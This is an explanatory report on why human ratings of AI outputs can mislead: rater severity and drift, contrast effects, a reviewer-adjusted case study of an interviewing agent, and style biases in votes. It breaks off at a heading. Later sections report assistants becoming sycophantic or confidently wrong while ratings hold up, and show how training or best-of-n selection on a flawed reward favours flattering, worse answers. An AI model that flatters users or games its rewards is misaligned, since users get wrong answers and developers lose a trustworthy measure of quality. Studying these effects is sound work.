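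| Measure | Every answer slightly worse | 1% of answers ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 5s | 550 | 12,000 |
| Average score | 550 | 1,600 |
| Share of 1s and 2s | 35,000 | 800 |

Counting 1s and 2s is the best way to detect a rare but serious fault, because almost nothing else produces such low scores, but it is by far the worst way to detect a slight general decline, which mostly turns 5s into 4s. The average is a reasonable compromise. A team that doesn't know which kind of fault to expect could track both the average and the share of low scores, requiring somewhat stronger evidence for each to limit false alarms.

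Rare bad ratings can be very informative when the things being rated differ a lot. Most eBay sellers have almost entirely positive feedback, but Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) calculate in *Learning from Online Ratings* that a seller's type can be identified correctly from ratings more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. This figure comes from a model of how buyers rate, fitted to eBay data. Telling types of seller apart is also probably easier than noticing that one seller has become slightly worse.

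## Do raters use the scale in the same way, and keep to it over time?

An average rating can fall because outputs got worse, because different people are giving the ratings, or because the same people have become stricter. It can also hide a real decline if new raters are more generous or existing raters become more lenient.

### Habits that differ between people

Survey researchers use the term "response styles" for people's habits in using a rating scale. Someone with an acquiescent style tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, and might agree with both "This answer was complete" and "This answer left something out". Someone with an extreme style favours the ends of the scale, while someone with a midpoint style stays near the middle.

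Researchers who study exam marking have a similar list of rater effects, which includes severity, central tendency and halo effects. Central tendency is much the same as a midpoint style, and Eckes and Jin (2021) treat it as the opposite of an extreme style. A halo effect occurs when one impression affects all the other scores, as when a rater who likes a chatbot's friendly tone also gives it high marks for accuracy.

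Even careful raters can differ in severity or avoid the top score. Eckes found that examiners of a German test for foreign students differed strongly in severity, although their overall ratings were fairly consistent. Google Research's *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* reports that raters rarely give a 5 even to recordings of real people, probably because people generally avoid the ends of a scale.

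Some of these habits cancel out when the same people rate both versions of a system, and others don't.

| Habit | Effect on the difference between two versions rated by the same people |
|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Mostly cancels |
| Acquiescence | Mostly cancels if the question stays the same |
| Extreme style | Makes the difference look larger |
| Midpoint style, central tendency | Makes the difference look smaller |
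| Halo | Can hide a fault in one quality or spread it to all of them |

Suppose a chatbot satisfies its users 80% of the time. Extreme raters give it a 5 when they are satisfied and a 1 when they aren't, so their average is 4.2. Moderate raters give it a 4 or a 2, so their average is 3.6. If the chatbot gets worse and satisfies people only 75% of the time, the average falls by 0.2 among the extreme raters and by 0.1 among the moderate ones. The decline is equally hard to detect in both groups, because the extreme raters' scores also vary twice as much.

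A change in the mix of users is more serious. If half the users have an extreme style, the overall average is 3.9. If that share drops to a quarter, the average falls to 3.75 even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The real decline from 80% to 75% would also have lowered the average to 3.75, so you can't tell from the average alone which of the two happened. Launching in a new country or making a paid product free could change the mix of users in this way.

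In an A/B test, random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of users, but when ratings are tracked over a year, that mix can change. Published studies often don't give enough detail to check for this problem. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, examined 80 papers on synthetic speech and found that many didn't properly report how evaluators were recruited or where they came from. Their own listening tests showed that such details can significantly change the results.

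Differences between raters affect average scores even when a team recruits in the same way each time. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 of Google's listening tests, each with about 1,000 ratings. Average scores on a 1-to-5 scale moved by 0.068 points between runs, nearly three times as much as the usual standard error predicts. The prediction was accurate once they allowed for the similarity between ratings by the same listener. A standard error nearly three times too small means that 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 125 independent ones.

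For side-by-side preferences, the usual standard error was too small by a factor of only about 1.7. We would expect this if much of the extra variation came from some raters scoring more harshly than others, because a comparison removes that difference. *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) recommends giving each rater fewer clips, which makes results more repeatable at no extra cost.

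### The many-facet Rasch model

If raters score some of the same outputs, a statistical model can estimate each rater's severity and adjust the scores for it. The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier, does this by separating the system's quality from the prompt's difficulty, the rater's severity and the thresholds between scores.

Suppose the system's quality exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2 units, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A rater of average severity (0 in the model) gives a 5 about 57% of the time and averages 4.5. A rater who is one unit stricter gives a 5 about 26% of the time and averages 3.9. If the system got one unit worse, the first rater's average would also fall to 3.9.

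Overlap between raters makes it possible to separate differences in their severity from changes in output quality. Suppose one rater works in both March and April, and a second joins in April. If they rate similar outputs in April, the difference between their scores shows how much harsher or more lenient the second rater is. The difference between the first rater's March and April scores shows the change in quality.

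A rater's severity cancels exactly on the model's scale of quality, but only roughly in the scores. If quality falls by 0.3 units, the average score falls by 0.15 points for the first rater and 0.24 for the stricter one, who gives fewer 5s and so has more scores that can drop. Strict raters are therefore useful for detecting a decline, and the stricter one here could do it with about 40% fewer ratings.

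The basic model assumes that all raters have the same thresholds, so it can't represent response styles. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives each rater separate thresholds and allows some raters to be more consistent than others. These extra terms need more data, so a team with three reviewers and a few hundred ratings may not be able to estimate them well.

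Fitting the model can also show that a scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models' ratings of hateful social media comments. On a question about violence, the language models agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76). But the thresholds for the five possible answers were out of order, so the middle answers didn't mark steady steps up the scale. Human ratings showed the same problem on a question about genocide, and the dataset's creators reduced its five answers to two.

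Language models also differed in severity. Across 33 of them, more capable models tended to set a higher bar for calling something hateful. A team that upgrades its automatic judge may therefore see scores change because the new judge differs in severity, as can happen when a team hires a new reviewer.

### Standards that move

The same rater's standards may change over time. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes rater drift as raters unintentionally redefining their criteria, and summarises several studies of it. Lunz and Stahl (1990) followed examiners of essays and oral exams over three grading periods and found that their severity was significantly unstable. Myford (1991) found that judges of dramatic performances changed significantly within a month, whatever their level of expertise. Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied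 trained markers on a large exam over seven days and found that their severity varied from day to day.

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift in raters' standards within a scoring session from differences between sessions. A team can reduce the effect of drift within a session by mixing old and new outputs in random order. If raters score all the old outputs in the morning and all the new ones in the afternoon, any change in their standards during the day will look like a change in quality.

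Drift over years is harder to correct for. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed a large group of examiners of written English from 2002 to 2014. Individual examiners' severity and consistency weren't stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. Past data became less useful as examiners joined and left the group. A correction based on a reviewer's severity last year may therefore no longer apply.

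Drift can also be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, that markers became slightly stricter on short English answers, and that essay markers became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, equivalent to about 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

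That result probably doesn't extend to most ratings of AI. Exam programmes train their markers and check their work, but nobody trains the users who press a thumbs-up button. A student's final result may also combine human marks with machine-marked questions, which would dilute any drift in the human marks. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* examined another large exam and found that ignoring changes in markers' severity gave misleading results. The error was detectable because markers had re-scored the first year's papers.

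How much drift matters also depends on what the ratings are for. In Park's simulations, changes in raters' severity had little effect on whether essays ended up in the right category, while changes in how well raters could tell good essays from bad ones mattered more. But Park used a statistical model that estimates each rater's criteria. A plain average doesn't correct for these differences, so a change in severity shifts the average even if quality stays the same.

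### When raters have seen something better

A mediocre answer can seem worse after an excellent one. The model by Mignemi and colleagues allows for this contrast effect by letting each score depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. Over a longer period, people may get used to better systems and expect more from all of them. Either effect, or both, could lower the ratings of a system that hasn't changed.

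The best evidence comes from synthetic speech, because researchers have kept recordings from old systems and can ask people to rate them again. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that the same researchers later found that including either better or worse systems affects scores.

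*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) reports a larger test, in which 304 listeners rated samples from 187 sources, mostly old systems but also some real human speech. Within each past competition, the new ranking was close to the original, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but the scores typically differed from the originals by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The old ratings therefore predicted the new rankings well but the new scores poorly.

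These results don't show whether the old systems lost points because better systems were in the same test or because listeners had come to expect more. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested the effect of the other systems directly. They repeated the test with only the best 93 sources, then the best 46, 23 and 11, using new listeners each time. One system from 2011 scored 4.12 among all 187 sources, 3.23 among the best 23 and 2.84 among the best 11, five of which were real human speech.

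The 1.28-point drop probably overstates the effect of contrast. It was the largest of many, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the system's original ranking was unreliable. The original listeners were also Japanese, while the new ones were native English speakers. But the last two tests both used English speakers, and the system still scored 0.39 points lower in the smaller one. Contrast is the most likely reason for this difference, though the smallest test had only 24 listeners.

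Testing only the best sources also made the ratings more sensitive. The best 11 sources form 55 pairs, and the original test found significant differences in only two of them. A test of those 11 sources alone found significant differences in 25 pairs, with only slightly more ratings per source. Listeners who hear only good sources spread their scores over more of the scale, which makes small differences easier to detect. Including some very bad outputs in a test can therefore make a slight decline harder to detect, because raters save their low scores for the worst outputs.

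Camp and colleagues' repeated tests are better evidence on rising expectations, because listeners heard only one system in each scoring test and couldn't compare it with others. Average scores changed by 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021, so any general shift was probably smaller than 0.04 points. But all the repeats took place within about a year of the originals, some much sooner, so expectations could still rise noticeably over several years.

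Published scores for Tacotron 2, a Google speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi point out this decline but say the scores aren't comparable, because the listeners, sentences and versions of the system differed. The decline is consistent with both contrast and rising expectations, but isn't good evidence for either.

None of these experiments re-rated an unchanged chatbot, so the size of the effect on chatbot ratings is unknown. It could be large, since many people use several chatbots and new versions appear every few months. A/B tests should mostly avoid the problem because both groups have similar expectations. But a thumbs-up rate tracked over a long period might fall after a competitor's release only because users have now seen better answers.

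### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito's study of an interviewing agent from micro1, a recruitment company, shows how much a change of raters can matter in practice. Reviewers scored the 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one a fortnight from March to August 2026. The researchers averaged the share of checks passed in each of the checklist's nine groups, which included response delays and audio quality. They expressed the result in standard deviations, each equal to the typical spread between recordings.

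Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. From that date, Reviewer B scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. B was stricter than A by 0.79 standard deviations.

This difference changes the average even if the agent stays the same:

$$\text{change in average} = \text{change in agent} - 0.79 \times \text{change in B's share}$$

If B takes over half of a batch, the average falls by 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the average by 0.34. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.48 between 9 May and 10 August, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because B's stricter scoring offset most of the improvement.

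From March to August, the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations per month. Once adjusted for reviewer, they rose by 0.10 per month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.12 per month. Zhang and Esposito also smoothed the adjusted scores, giving less weight to noisy batches, and estimated a total improvement of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07.

More recordings wouldn't have solved the problem, because the reviewers caused a shift of 0.34, more than six times the standard error of the average for a batch of 300 recordings (about 0.05). The batch, which reflects when the interview took place, explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewers' identities raised this to 16.2%.

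A change in raters can also hide a decline. If B had left the team in August, just as the agent got 0.34 standard deviations worse, the average rating would have stayed flat.

Adding a fixed amount to all of B's scores also wouldn't be enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on response delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The two mostly agreed on events such as frozen video, which leave less room for judgment. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches. Without an adjustment for each type of problem, the company might have sent engineers to fix delays that hadn't got any worse.

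### If both reviewers drifted together

The adjustment depends on each reviewer's standards staying the same. Zhang and Esposito partly checked this by comparing reviewers A and B on each of the nine batches both had rated. B was stricter every time, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance would usually produce. Zhang and Esposito conclude that assuming a constant gap is good enough for tracking changes over months but not for judging a single batch.

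This check can't detect a drift that both reviewers share. Suppose the agent never changed, but A and B both became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations per month. The gap between them would stay the same, and the adjusted scores would rise by 0.1 per month, almost exactly as observed. A's scores, taken alone, would also rise. Comparing reviewers within a batch shows only how they differ from each other, so Zhang and Esposito have to assume there was no shared drift. The company could have tested this by having reviewers score some old recordings again.

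Zhang and Esposito find the assumption plausible because the checklist stayed the same and the reviewers didn't change jobs. The exam studies give some reason for doubt, since trained markers drifted in several of them. So does the timing of the largest jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations. It came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last update to the live agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of that update, an unrecorded change or a different mix of candidates. Alternatively, A and B may have discussed how to apply the checklist and both become more lenient. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would explain why the scores jumped while the gap between the two reviewers stayed about the same.

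On the other hand, the improvement was concentrated in areas that engineers had worked on. The share of interviews with a problem in the conversation's structure fell from 63% to 23%, while handling of interruptions didn't improve. If reviewers had become generally more lenient, we might expect both to improve. Three other groups also stayed flat, but they provide little evidence about leniency because nearly all recordings already had full marks on them.

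Reviewers also gave each recording an overall impression from 1 to 10, the closest thing in the study to a satisfaction rating. These impressions didn't clearly rise with the checklist scores. Zhang and Esposito describe them as drifting down on A's scale, although their estimate for A is a slight upward trend, indistinguishable from zero. Impressions could have failed to rise with the checklist scores because reviewers noticed fewer faults but also became harder to please. They may also depend on things the checklist didn't cover.

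### Complaints as a second measure

Support tickets provide a check on shared drift, because candidates who complain aren't using the reviewers' checklist. Like ratings, though, complaints come only from people who choose to give them:

$$\frac{\text{complaints}}{\text{interview}} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

If 4% of interviews fail and 10% of the affected candidates complain, the company gets 40 complaints per 10,000 interviews. If the failure rate rises to 5% but only 8% of those candidates complain, it still gets 40.

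Between 5 May and 17 September, interview tickets per day rose slightly, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, so tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The ratio of interview tickets to technical-issue tickets, which came from the same users through the same system, fell faster, by 10% a month.

The mix of candidates also changed. Referrals brought in 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito think that people who don't know anyone at the company may be more willing to complain. That would have pushed complaints up, so the fall in tickets would understate the improvement. But if these applicants were less likely to know where to complain, the fall could overstate it.

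The result also depends on which dates are included. If the analysis stops at the end of August, when the scored recordings also end, the monthly fall is 8% relative to technical tickets and 4% per interview, and neither is statistically significant. Starting in June instead of May gives a much steeper fall, but tickets were near a peak then. The results for all these periods point to an improvement, which makes it less likely that the reviewers' higher scores came only from more lenient standards, but they don't establish how much of the 0.53 increase was real.

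## Which faults lower a rating, and which go unnoticed?

Even raters whose standards never change can only mark down a fault if they notice it, and they may not mind every fault they notice. When a fault affects some of a system's answers, the average rating falls by roughly

$$\text{fall in average} = \text{share of answers with the fault} \times \text{share of raters who notice} \times \text{points they take off}$$

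Suppose an update adds a fault to 10% of answers, and raters who notice it take off 2 points on a 1-to-5 scale. If everyone notices, the average falls by 0.2 points. If single ratings typically vary by about one point, detecting that fall takes about 400 ratings per version. If only one rater in five notices, the average falls by 0.04 points, and detecting it takes about 9,800 ratings per version.

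### Refusals and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of fault affects ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, including refusal of a reasonable request, going off topic, repetition, factual errors, and inconsistency (misrepresenting something in the request).

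The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far the overall score dropped when each error was present. Refusals lowered it most, followed by factual errors and inconsistency, which had much smaller effects. Four types of error had no measurable effect, probably because each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

Raters almost always noticed when an answer had nothing to do with the question. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a pair of texts, one of which the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers scored that text lower more than 97% of the time. If a bug sent people answers to other users' questions, ratings would probably fall quickly.

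Factual errors may matter more to people than their small measured effect suggests. The regression could only use errors that crowdworkers had marked, and they agreed less about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable marks make an error's effect look smaller than it is. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the off-topic texts, which looks like a halo effect, since the question doesn't affect whether an answer's facts are true.

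### How a confident tone hides errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

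| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors in the hesitant answers about three times as often as in the assertive ones, while the researchers found errors in the hesitant answers half as often as in the assertive ones. A company that made its model more confident and less accurate could therefore see fewer reported errors.

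The researchers' percentages seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, for example 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 hesitant ones. With so few, the higher error rate in assertive answers may be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers is stronger. Their figure was 22 points below the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points below for hesitant ones, and that gap probably isn't due to chance. But the researchers knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise the tone, so their judgments may have been biased. They also combined several crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common one, so individual crowdworkers probably noticed more errors than the table suggests. The models date from 2023, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones.

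Another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, compared with 0.53 for the complexity of the language. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raises scores. The instruction to sound hesitant also made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, which would have lowered scores regardless of tone.

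### The cost of checking

A reader notices an answer's tone, length and layout just by reading it. To check whether it is correct, they have to look something up, run the code, or ask someone who knows. Ratings therefore tend to follow the qualities that are easiest to see.

Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. They paid £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of texts, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, so a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes checking both texts for several types of error. That isn't enough time to verify every step of a how-to guide, and payment per pair rewards fast work. Ordinary users aren't paid, though they have more reason to care whether the answer is right.

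Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had twelve programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, made errors in 52% of its answers to a larger set of 517 questions. The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, although all of them tried out part of at least one solution. They often missed errors that they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation. Seven of the twelve said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

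The programmers preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. They rated human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. These averages reflected a large difference in accuracy, even though the programmers missed many individual errors. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, but that figure depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong, so it doesn't show that they liked wrong answers better.

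Like looking things up, careful reading takes effort. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (March 2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5 had answered 15 reasoning questions correctly. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers to wrong ones but left the reasoning intact. Nobody needed outside information to find the errors, and no answer was longer than 150 words. Even so, participants recognised wrong answers only 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the short and long answers seem to have misled participants.

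Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may help people notice errors. The evidence is weak because there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, and the medium-length errors may just have been easier to spot. The low overall rate at which people noticed errors is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on comparing lengths.

Signs of confidence can also affect people more than accuracy does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. On a 7-point scale, their confidence in their decisions was about 0.25 points higher when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. The type of explanation they saw made no difference. However, they were rating their own decisions,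 and people may rate the system itself differently.

In one study described in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), well-judged expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance on the task. The paper also summarises earlier research in which people were more likely to check an answer themselves if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Confident wording may therefore hide errors both by making an answer seem right and by making people less likely to check it.

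### Bold text, vocabulary and length

The largest recent study of style is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analysed 137,293 votes, not counting ties, from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The study extended the Bradley-Terry model with measures of how the two answers differed in formatting, length and language. Each effect is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer, with the other features and the models' identities held constant.

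More bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, greater length with 8% and a more varied vocabulary with 17%. For two otherwise equal models, these correspond to win rates of 52.6%, 52.0% and 53.9%. Even small effects like these matter, because the declines that developers need to detect are also small. Cohere's 4-bit models won 46.2% of comparisons on average. If bold text causes people to vote for an answer, adding one standard deviation of it would raise their win rate to about 48.8%. Detecting the decline would then take about 13,600 comparisons instead of 1,400.

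Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after a single question but only 3% higher odds after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. This may be because people see bold text at a glance but notice varied vocabulary only by reading. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so longer conversations may involve different people or different kinds of questions.

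Zilinskas and colleagues also used their model to remove the influence of style from the rankings, which moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index that combines many benchmarks, but the fully adjusted ranking had a correlation of only 0.64. If style were only a bias, removing it should have raised the correlation. Better models may use more headings and bold text because these make answers easier to follow, so the adjustment may also remove some real quality. To settle this, researchers would have to change the formatting of the same answers and see whether people's votes changed.

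When quantization leaves a model's style mostly unchanged, style should have little effect on the comparison. Style is more likely to skew the comparison when it changes along with accuracy, as in the earlier example of an update that made answers longer but less accurate.

### Faults that people notice but tolerate

Some faults barely lower ratings even when people recognise them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each, all written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The responses included true answers, hallucinations (plausible but false answers) and, in most groups, refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. They also rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers, so they had at least partly noticed the problem.

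This result, from much newer models, supports the earlier finding that refusals lower scores most. It also suggests that ratings could rise while quality declines. If an update makes a model guess when it would previously have said that it didn't know, users will get more false answers and may be more satisfied. Explaining a refusal made people less dissatisfied with it, but only when refusals were infrequent. Refusing some questions did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate.

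The questions came from a public benchmark, so participants didn't have to act on the answers. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together might prefer a refusal to an answer they knew was false. But users who press thumbs up usually do so before finding out whether the answer is true.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested sycophancy, a fault that users may like. They used GPT-5.4-mini to create four assistants: one instructed to put accuracy above agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. In an automated test where a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers, the accuracy-focused assistant scored 82%, the one without special instructions 60%, and the more sycophantic of the other two 9%.

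About 400 people then each used one of the assistants, either to discuss political questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic assistants didn't differ significantly, despite the fall from 60% to 9% in the automatic test. But each study had about 50 people per assistant, so it could reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation.

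The users' ratings may have been reasonable, because the automatic test used factual questions, while the users discussed opinions and polished emails. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between the assistants, so the accurate one may have been no better for this task. The result shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to how an assistant behaves on tasks that its raters didn't try.

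### Students rating their teachers

Universities have for decades asked students to rate their teachers, and researchers have compared the ratings with how much students learn. The best studies use large courses split into parallel classes with different teachers. All the classes take the same exam, so researchers can check whether the classes with the highest-rated teachers get the best results.

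In 1981, Cohen combined 68 such comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.43. At that correlation, if you picked two classes at random, the one with the higher-rated teacher would have the better exam results about 64% of the time. Many universities took this as evidence that the ratings were valid.

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that small studies had inflated the correlation between students' ratings of teaching and how much they learned. Some studies covered only five classes, and a few reported correlations above 0.9. A small study needs a very large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Across 97 comparisons, they found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after they corrected for this bias. For the 34 comparisons that accounted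 for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated teachers. The evidence rules out a strong relationship, but the correlation of 0.12 across all the studies is consistent with a weak one. At 0.12, the class with the higher-rated teacher would do better about 54% of the time. An earlier review, Clayson's *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* (2009), reports that researchers had reached no general consensus on whether these ratings are valid.

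### Patients rating their doctors

In medicine, higher satisfaction may even be associated with worse outcomes. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had answered five questions about their care. Four covered how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and the fifth was an overall score. The researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

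The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 9% more on health care in the following year than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Among the 36,428 people with mortality data, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of death (95% interval 5% to 53%) over an average of about four years. But they had slightly lower odds of an emergency visit, so not every measure suggested worse care.

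One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. Another is that seriously ill people depend on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving out patients who had poor health and several chronic diseases, and the extra risk rose to 44%. That result counts against the second explanation, but people can be ill in ways that a survey doesn't record. Since nobody assigned patients to satisfying or unsatisfying doctors, the study can't show that satisfaction, or whatever produced it, caused the deaths.

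In slides from UCLA, Hays rejects the idea that patients can be "satisfied" to death. He argues that patients are the best source of information on whether doctors communicate well and staff are polite, and that surveys complement measures of technical quality. This is a fair defence of the survey that Fenton and colleagues used, which mostly asked about communication, but it doesn't justify using the answers to judge whether the treatment was right. Hays also cites a 2007 study in which a measure of the process of care had no significant relationship with physical health, so patients' ratings aren't the only measure of quality that can fail to predict outcomes.

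### What carries over to AI

Students and patients can't easily tell whether they would have learned more from another teacher or whether another treatment would have worked better, so their ratings may depend mostly on how well the teacher or doctor communicated. A chatbot's user can similarly rate a clear, friendly answer highly before discovering that it was wrong.

The correlations themselves can't be applied to chatbots, because they come from comparing different teachers and different patients, but a company wants to know whether one system has changed. Students might be unable to tell which of two competent lecturers teaches them more, but they would notice if one stopped preparing lectures. Exam results and deaths also have many causes besides the teacher or doctor, which weakens any correlation with ratings, while the accuracy of a chatbot's answer depends much more directly on the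 chatbot.

AI users can also test some answers immediately. A programmer who runs faulty code may see an error message within seconds, before giving a rating. We should therefore expect ratings to fall more for code that crashes than for code that runs but gives slightly wrong results, and to fall least for bad advice whose effects take years to appear.

### When the user is the best judge

For some purposes, users' opinion of an answer is nearly the same as its quality. If someone asks for a warmer birthday message, their opinion of its warmth is better evidence than an expert's. The same applies to jokes, the tone of an email and whether an explanation is easy to read. A fall in ratings of these qualities is itself a decline, so it doesn't need to be confirmed by an independent test.

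There is some evidence that people find readability easier to judge than other qualities. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts written by people with LLM-revised versions. They found most of the questions difficult because the answers were so subjective, but clarity was an exception. Clarity was also among the qualities on which they most strongly preferred the revised versions. That makes sense, because people who use a model to improve a text often ask it for clearer writing.

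Readers can judge whether a text seemed clear but not always whether they understood it correctly. An explanation can be easy to read because it leaves out the difficult part. Many answers combine qualities that users can judge with others that they can't. Someone who asks a chatbot for a command to delete old accounts from a database can tell whether the explanation is easy to follow, but has to test the command on a copy of the database to find out whether it deletes the right accounts.

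## What happens when a model is trained to raise its ratings?

When a model is trained on ratings, its ratings can rise while the quality of its outputs stays the same or falls. Training makes whatever earns high ratings more common, including a confident tone, agreement with the user and errors that raters overlook.

### How selection changes what a rating means

A rating that is a good guide to ordinary answers can still be a poor guide to the highest-rated ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4. The reward depends 60% on quality and 40% on a misleading feature, which could be flattery, for example. If only the rare answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54,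 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

The better of the two common answers gets the higher reward, so a developer who checked a few random answers would probably think the reward worked well. But suppose the system uses best-of-n sampling, which means it writes several answers each time and shows the user the one with the highest reward.

| Answers to choose from | Average reward | Average quality |
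|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With four answers to choose from, the system usually shows the better of the common answers, so quality improves. With 100, it shows the rare bad answer 87% of the time. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect because it makes high-reward answers more likely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

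Random noise alone wouldn't cause the decline. If quality and noise both follow a bell-shaped distribution, selecting for high ratings gives

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = r \times \text{gain in rating}$$

where r is the reliability of a single rating. With a reliability of 0.37, as in the speaking test described earlier, answers rated one point higher are only 0.37 points better on average. Noise therefore makes progress look larger than it is, but quality still improves. For quality to fall, raters or the reward model usually have to make a systematic mistake, such as scoring flattery too highly.

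### Too much training on a reward model

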